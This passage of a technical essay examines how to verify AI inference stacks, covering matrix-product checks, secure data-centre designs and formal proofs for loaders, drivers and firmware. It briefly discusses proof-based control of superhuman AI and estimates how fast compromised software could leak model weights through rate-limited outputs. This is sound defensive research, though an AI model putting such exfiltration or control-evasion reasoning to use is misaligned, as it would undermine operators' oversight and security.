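Checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than repeating it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Slalom*, used a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised. To check whether C = AB, a trusted processor chooses a random vector r and tests whether

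A(Br) = Cr.

To multiply a 64-by-256 matrix by a 256-by-512 matrix, the GPU performs about 8.4 million multiplications of single numbers, and the test needs about 180,000. If the entries of r come from a large enough set of numbers, a wrong C almost never passes the test. The GPU, its driver and its libraries are therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base for the correctness of these matrix products.

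Slalom also hides a user's data from the GPU by adding random numbers to it before sending it. However, it has to convert the model's numbers to integers, because rounding errors would make the equation fail. The trusted processor has to perform the other operations itself and exchange data with the GPU at every step, which slows the model down.

TrustGuard, a research design that Cankaya discusses, uses a small separate chip to repeat all of an ordinary processor's arithmetic and hold back any output until it has finished checking. The prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware description, because the chip does not have to schedule instructions or manage memory the way the main processor does. A similar chip for a GPU would probably save much less, since a GPU devotes far more of its circuits to arithmetic.

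Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the isolated computers. They are still slow. zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens, so proving a sample of 3,000 passes would take the same GPU about 28 days. Like Slalom, these proofs work with integers, so their results can differ slightly from those of the original program.

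### Building a data centre with less in it

An operator could also leave out most of the complexity from the start. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that would only run trained models and are intended to withstand the most capable state attackers. Designers would divide the system into strictly separated partitions, connect them with one-way links, and give each component only the features it needs. They would use formal methods for the most critical components and for the protocols between partitions.

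A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. In an optical version that Cankaya describes, the sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser, so even malicious software there cannot send anything back along the link. People can confirm this by inspecting the parts, so the software at the receiving end is not part of the trusted computing base for the claim that nothing flows back.

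An inference service still has to send answers, and compromised software could hide pieces of the weights in them. One-way links can reduce the number of exits, which makes it easier to limit how fast data leaves. Suppose the weights occupy one terabyte and the facility sends at most 100,000 bytes of answers per second. Even if the answers contained nothing but stolen weights, copying the whole model would take about 116 days. A limit this low would also restrict how many customers the facility could serve.

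RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. With fixed software, engineers would not have to keep repairing proofs, but they would find it harder to patch a newly discovered flaw or adopt a faster GPU kernel. Limited connectivity would rule out many assistants that search the web or work in a customer's email account.

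RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers existing technology sufficient and urges governments and companies to begin detailed design and prototyping. Until someone builds a prototype, the cost and the difficulty of running such a facility will remain uncertain.

### Which properties the designs protect

| Design | Confidentiality | Isolation | Correct computation |
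|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver in its own virtual machine | not for data on that GPU | yes, for the host | no |
| VECODI | yes, unless the inference code has a flaw | yes, for the Secure World | shows which code ran, not that the code is right |
| Honeycomb | yes | yes | prevents tampering, not wrong arithmetic |
| Cankaya's re-execution | no, for the original servers | no | yes, for sampled requests, after the event |
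| Slalom | yes, for users' data | no | yes, for matrix multiplications |
| RAND's data centre | yes | yes, between partitions | aims to prevent manipulation; wrong arithmetic needs other checks |

Most of these designs protect confidentiality or isolation, partly because a small component can enforce those properties more easily than it can check a computation. Honeycomb's monitor has to track who owns a page of memory, but it doesn't have to interpret the numbers in the page. Checking a computation generally requires repeating it, and only some operations have a shortcut like the test for matrix multiplication.

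Many AI companies and their customers want secrecy from such designs. A white paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for example, focuses on keeping users' data and model weights secret. A service could meet this goal and still give customers wrong answers because of a compiler fault like the one that affected Claude in 2025.

Re-execution and Slalom can also detect some hardware faults that inspecting a program would miss, such as a worn chip or a flipped bit in a weight.

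## Which layers could be verified

Even with confinement and result checking, people still have to trust some components, including the monitor, the checker, and every layer that nobody has found a way to confine. Engineers can use five tests to help judge which of these components they could prove correct.

### Five tests

1. Specification: can someone write down precisely what the component must do?
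2. Size: is the component small, or can engineers separate out a small part that enforces the property?
3. Documentation: do the people writing the proof have the source code and an accurate description of the hardware?
4. Stability: does the component change slowly enough for the proof to keep up?
5. Modelling: do existing models cover the concurrency and rounding that the component depends on?

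AI has made the specification test more important, because a model can search for a proof only after someone has stated what to prove. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes this point about the companies now building AI systems to verify software, and adds that a program can still behave in ways its designers did not anticipate. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) distinguishes between things that are difficult and things that are only expensive. Long proofs are becoming only expensive, but specifying a component is still difficult if its developers have never settled what it should do. For example, an inference server that runs out of GPU memory halfway through two conversations could pause either one or drop both. Any of these might be acceptable, but a specification has to state which ones are.

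A trial on Linux illustrates the size test. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify Linux's code for the handshake in WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, takes roughly 1,200 lines, about 0.004% of Linux. The project aims to produce a machine-checked proof, written with AI assistance, that these lines are memory safe and follow the protocol. Although their source code is separate, they share memory with the rest of Linux, so a faulty driver could still overwrite the handshake's keys. A successful proof would rule out many flaws in the handshake, but the rest of Linux would remain in the trusted computing base.

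Stability matters less now that agents can repair proofs, as they did for xv6, though a GPU driver changes far more between releases.

### Verdicts for each component

A component that fails these tests for full correctness may still pass them for a narrower property, such as memory safety. Memory safety has almost the same definition for every program, so nobody has to work out what a program is for before proving that it is memory-safe. SRI International (2025) charts formal methods by effort and coverage, including theorem proving and "invisible" formal methods. A compiler's type checker is one invisible method, because programmers benefit from it without writing any proofs.

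The table therefore gives one verdict for a useful partial property and another for full correctness. "Provable if rewritten" means engineers would first have to restructure or replace the code. "Checkable only run by run" means a checker can examine each result, but a proof covering every input is unlikely. The verdicts are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not published findings. The last column mentions any relevant completed proofs.

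| Component | Tests it fails | Partial property | Full correctness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors loader | none | memory safety: provable with current methods | provable with current methods | short specification, no concurrency or rounding |
| Encryption library | none | memory safety: provable with current methods | provable with current methods | exact public standards; the verified library HACL* is fast enough for practical use |
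| Access rules | stability | no request beyond the policy: provable with current methods | likely to stay trusted | solvers can recheck every change, but no one model covers all of a cluster's settings |
| Python packages | specification, size, stability | memory safety of some compiled parts: provable with current methods | likely to stay trusted | too many authors and too few written specifications |
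| Serving software | specification, stability | each request uses only cache blocks it may use: provable if rewritten | checkable only run by run | the block table is separable; repeating requests tests the rest |
| PyTorch and its compiler | size, stability, modelling | memory safety: provable if rewritten | checkable only run by run | about 2,000 operators, many with unhandled boundary cases |
| GPU kernels with public source | modelling | accesses within bounds, no data races: provable with current methods | checkable only run by run | ProofWright proved the partial property for many; LARK's proofs leave out rounding |
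| cuBLAS and cuDNN | documentation, modelling | memory safety: likely to stay trusted | checkable only run by run | closed source, but some results are cheap to check |
| Compilers and assembler for GPU kernels | documentation, stability | one translation is right: checkable only run by run | provable if rewritten | CompCert shows that it is possible; ptxas is closed |
| CUDA runtime | documentation, stability | memory safety: provable if rewritten | likely to stay trusted | closed, and tied to each driver release |
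| Container runtime and GPU helper programs | modelling | touches only permitted files: provable if rewritten | provable if rewritten | fairly short specification, but a container can change its files at any moment |
| Kubernetes | size, stability | controllers reach the described state: provable if rewritten | likely to stay trusted | Anvil's proofs cover three small controllers |
| Linux | size, stability, modelling | memory safety of small parts: provable with current methods | likely to stay trusted | too large, and its parts share memory |
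| Privileged part of the GPU driver | all five | programs reach only permitted memory: provable if rewritten | likely to stay trusted | the isolation rule is short, but the hardware is poorly documented |
| Hypervisor | size | isolation: provable if rewritten | likely to stay trusted | SeKVM and AWS moved isolation into a small core |
| GPU firmware | documentation | no run-time errors: provable with current methods, by the maker | likely to stay trusted | Nvidia uses SPARK for some of it, but outsiders cannot read the code |
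| Management controller | size, documentation, stability | login cannot be bypassed: provable if rewritten | likely to stay trusted | many features, and a different version for each server maker |
| Chips | documentation | arithmetic circuits: provable with current methods, by the maker | checkable only run by run | a manufactured chip can differ from its design |

For cuBLAS, full correctness is easier to check than memory safety. Slalom's test can confirm a matrix product without access to the library's code, but it would not detect whether the GPU kernel had also read another customer's data. An operator who relies on result checking still needs another way to enforce isolation.

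Several verdicts depend on rewriting code, which AI may make cheaper. Galois cites TRACTOR, a US government programme for translating C programs into Rust, as evidence that AI can translate software on a large scale. Galois also wants tools that prove each translation is faithful to the original. Translation alone would give memory safety at most, so it would preserve other flaws, such as those in Nvidia's container toolkit.

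### An easy case: a model-file loader

The safetensors loader passes all five tests. Its format is public and changes little. The loader needs no concurrency and does no arithmetic on the weights, so it introduces no rounding error.

Let valid(f) mean that a file f obeys the format, and let arrays(f) be the named arrays that a valid file describes. The specification is then

load(f) = arrays(f) if valid(f), and load(f) = error otherwise.

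The specification must also allow for a computer running out of memory while loading a valid file. Most of the specification is the definition of valid(f), which includes the rule that each array's position in the file must match its dimensions. The rule uses ordinary whole numbers, but a program normally multiplies 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. Suppose a file claims to contain an array of single bytes with dimensions 2³² by 2³². The true size is 2⁶⁴ bytes, but a loader that didn't check for overflow would calculate 0 and accept an entry with no data behind it. Later code that relied on the dimensions could then read far outside the buffer. Hugging Face's loader already checks for this overflow, and a proof would show that no similar case remains.

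The safetensors format forbids two arrays with the same name. Its header is in JSON, a common text format that allows several spellings of the same name because a letter can also be written as a numeric code. A loader that compared only the spellings could miss a duplicate, and two programs might then read different weights from the same file. A company could test one set of weights and deploy the other.

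At the rates for xv6 and seL4, verifying a 1,000-line loader would take one person between about a month and 2.3 years. More recent work suggests it would be closer to a month. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Zeldovich, who helped verify xv6, is a co-author. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

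Anthropic calls part of the method "turning tests into proofs". The work revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. Like the xv6 proof, these proofs don't depend on the compiler. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, so people have to rely on the checker and read mainly the theorems. Security properties are narrower than load(f) = arrays(f), since a loader that never wrote outside a buffer could still swap two arrays.

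The full theorem would be worth having because the loader reads files from untrusted sources in the same process that holds customers' conversations. But even the full theorem would not show that the weights came from the right company, which requires a signature, or that they reached the GPU unchanged.

### A hard case: the closed GPU driver and its firmware

Nvidia's driver does best on the specification test, and only for isolation, where the rule fits on one line. Outsiders can read the source code of the privileged modules and could try to prove a conditional statement:

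if the firmware satisfies F and the GPU satisfies G, then the driver preserves isolation.

A proof of the driver would have to assume, among other things, that the firmware leaves the page tables alone and that the GPU hardware discards old address translations. Only Nvidia can check either assumption. When Nvidia moves a task from the driver to the firmware, the proof must assume more about the firmware, so it becomes easier but establishes less.

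An operator who installed a security update would lose the guarantee until someone repaired the proof, and Nvidia fixes driver flaws several times a year. Waiting for the repaired proof would leave known flaws unpatched.

Rewriting Nvidia's driver looks more promising than verifying the present one. Nvidia could move the code that changes GPU page tables into a small core, as the Columbia researchers did for KVM, and route every change from the rest of the driver through it. The firmware would also have to block such changes from any other source. Honeycomb's monitor does something similar for AMD's driver, but its designers had to infer rules that Nvidia's engineers could look up.

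If each customer gets a whole GPU and a separate virtual machine, the driver is no longer part of the trusted base for isolation, but the firmware still is. In confidential mode, the firmware also erases the GPU's memory between customers.

Nvidia could have the firmware verified without publishing its source. An independent inspector could read the source under a confidentiality agreement, rerun the proofs, build the firmware and publish its hash. If the build were reproducible, a customer could check that hash against the GPU's attestation report. The customer would still have to trust the inspector, the attestation mechanism and the chip, so for anyone outside Nvidia the firmware is still "likely to stay trusted".

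### How far down a proof can go

Some researchers want proofs that reach from software down to hardware. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only reliable way to control machines much more capable than people, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false statement. They propose hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements.

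*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme. It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows that the AI system meets the specification in that model. For a computing stack, the "world" is the processor, memory, attached devices and whatever an attacker can do to them.

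In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof holds only for a model of a system, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. He is mostly concerned with AI systems acting in the world, but computers provide examples too, such as Rowhammer, worn processor cores, Meltdown and the mistakes in the model of xv6's hardware.

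Supporters can answer that computers are much easier to model than the rest of the world, because engineers design circuits to behave like a simple digital model. The model can also include known physical faults. For example, it could let any one bit in each memory word flip at any time, and a proof could show that error correction always restores the word. That theorem would cover single-bit flips from Rowhammer, but not an attack that flips several bits in one word.

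Critics are right that an attacker will look for whatever the formal model omits. But an attacker who needs a physical fault or a processor flaw has fewer options than one who can use any bug in millions of lines of code. Most of the faults researchers have found in verified software were in the unverified code and assumptions around the proof, which supports this limited claim. That record does not justify calling a whole machine "provably safe" without listing the assumptions.

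#### Rounding

Supporters and sceptics also disagree about rounding. Supporters say that a proof can give an interval certain to contain a GPU's output, whatever order the GPU adds numbers in, so it doesn't have to predict the exact output. Sceptics reply that for a large model these intervals become too wide to be useful.

Simple interval arithmetic can overestimate a function's range because it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated. For example, if x can be anything from 0 to 1, x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives the interval from −1 to 1, because it computes the lower bound as 0 − 1 and the upper bound as 1 − 0. Splitting the range of x into ten equal parts narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But a function with 20 inputs, each split into ten parts, has 10²⁰ combinations to check, and a language model has far more than 20 inputs.

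Better methods track how values depend on each other, but tracking every dependence also takes too much computation. Yao and colleagues' experiments with TAO support the sceptics, because worst-case rounding bounds were loose enough to allow attacks. An operator who fixed the order of every operation would not need intervals.

The dispute over rounding mainly concerns correct computation. To prove isolation, engineers need an accurate model of page tables and direct memory access, but they can ignore the values of the weights. Confidentiality is harder to prove than isolation in one respect, because most hardware models omit timing and power consumption, which can reveal secrets.

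Dalrymple and colleagues' programme includes both proofs made before a system runs and checks made while it runs. The two camps therefore agree more on practical designs than they appear to. A small verified monitor that blocks forbidden memory accesses would fit the programme without needing an accurate model of anything outside the computer.

Galois also wants guarantees that span the stack. It lists three unfinished tasks: a single formal definition for each major language, verified compilers as fast as today's, and shared foundations so that proofs from different tools can be combined. Galois says all of this is achievable, but acknowledges that many behaviours are hard to model at the boundaries between languages, operating systems and hardware. Many of the assumptions in the seL4, SeKVM and xv6 proofs concern these boundaries.

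### Who could act

Hardware vendors have information that outsiders need for verification. Nvidia would give up the least by publishing a precise, machine-readable description of its GPUs' native instructions, as RISC-V International has done for its instruction set. Others could then build a checker for the output of ptxas without seeing the source code of ptxas or cuBLAS. The description might still help competitors, so Nvidia has a reason to refuse.

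Some cloud providers need much less cooperation because they design their own chips. The most useful next step for AI customers would be for AWS to finish the Nitro engine's proof for attached devices and run the engine on GPU servers. Google also needs less cooperation for its TPUs, because it designs the chips, develops XLA and operates the data centres.

According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs of an OpenAI model's mathematical results and verify them in minutes. A buyer of closed firmware can't check it this way, because a proof about a program is hard to interpret without the program. Large buyers, including AI companies, can make inspection a condition of purchase, and the contract could require access for an inspector whom both sides accept.

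AI companies can also start with code they control, because they write or adapt their own serving software and have the models that write proofs. Metz names Anthropic and OpenAI among the organisations working on software verification, along with the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence. If one company writes the program, the specification and the proof, someone outside it should at least review the specification, because a proof checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one customers need.

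Governments could pay for work that no single company has much reason to fund. A proof about a component of Linux would benefit every operator, including the competitors of whoever paid for it. Governments can also set conditions when they buy. A government ordering a secure data centre of the kind RAND proposes could require proofs for the most critical components before anyone had written code that was hard to verify.

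RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), which followed discussions with more than two dozen experts, proposes a faster approach, with technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. Practitioners from different sectors would examine what AI can currently do in code analysis, review the results of programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, and write guidance for infrastructure operators. The proposal covers critical infrastructure in general and is mostly about using AI to assess existing software, but the meetings could also help to choose what to verify, since operators know which components they share and which they could not replace quickly after an attack.
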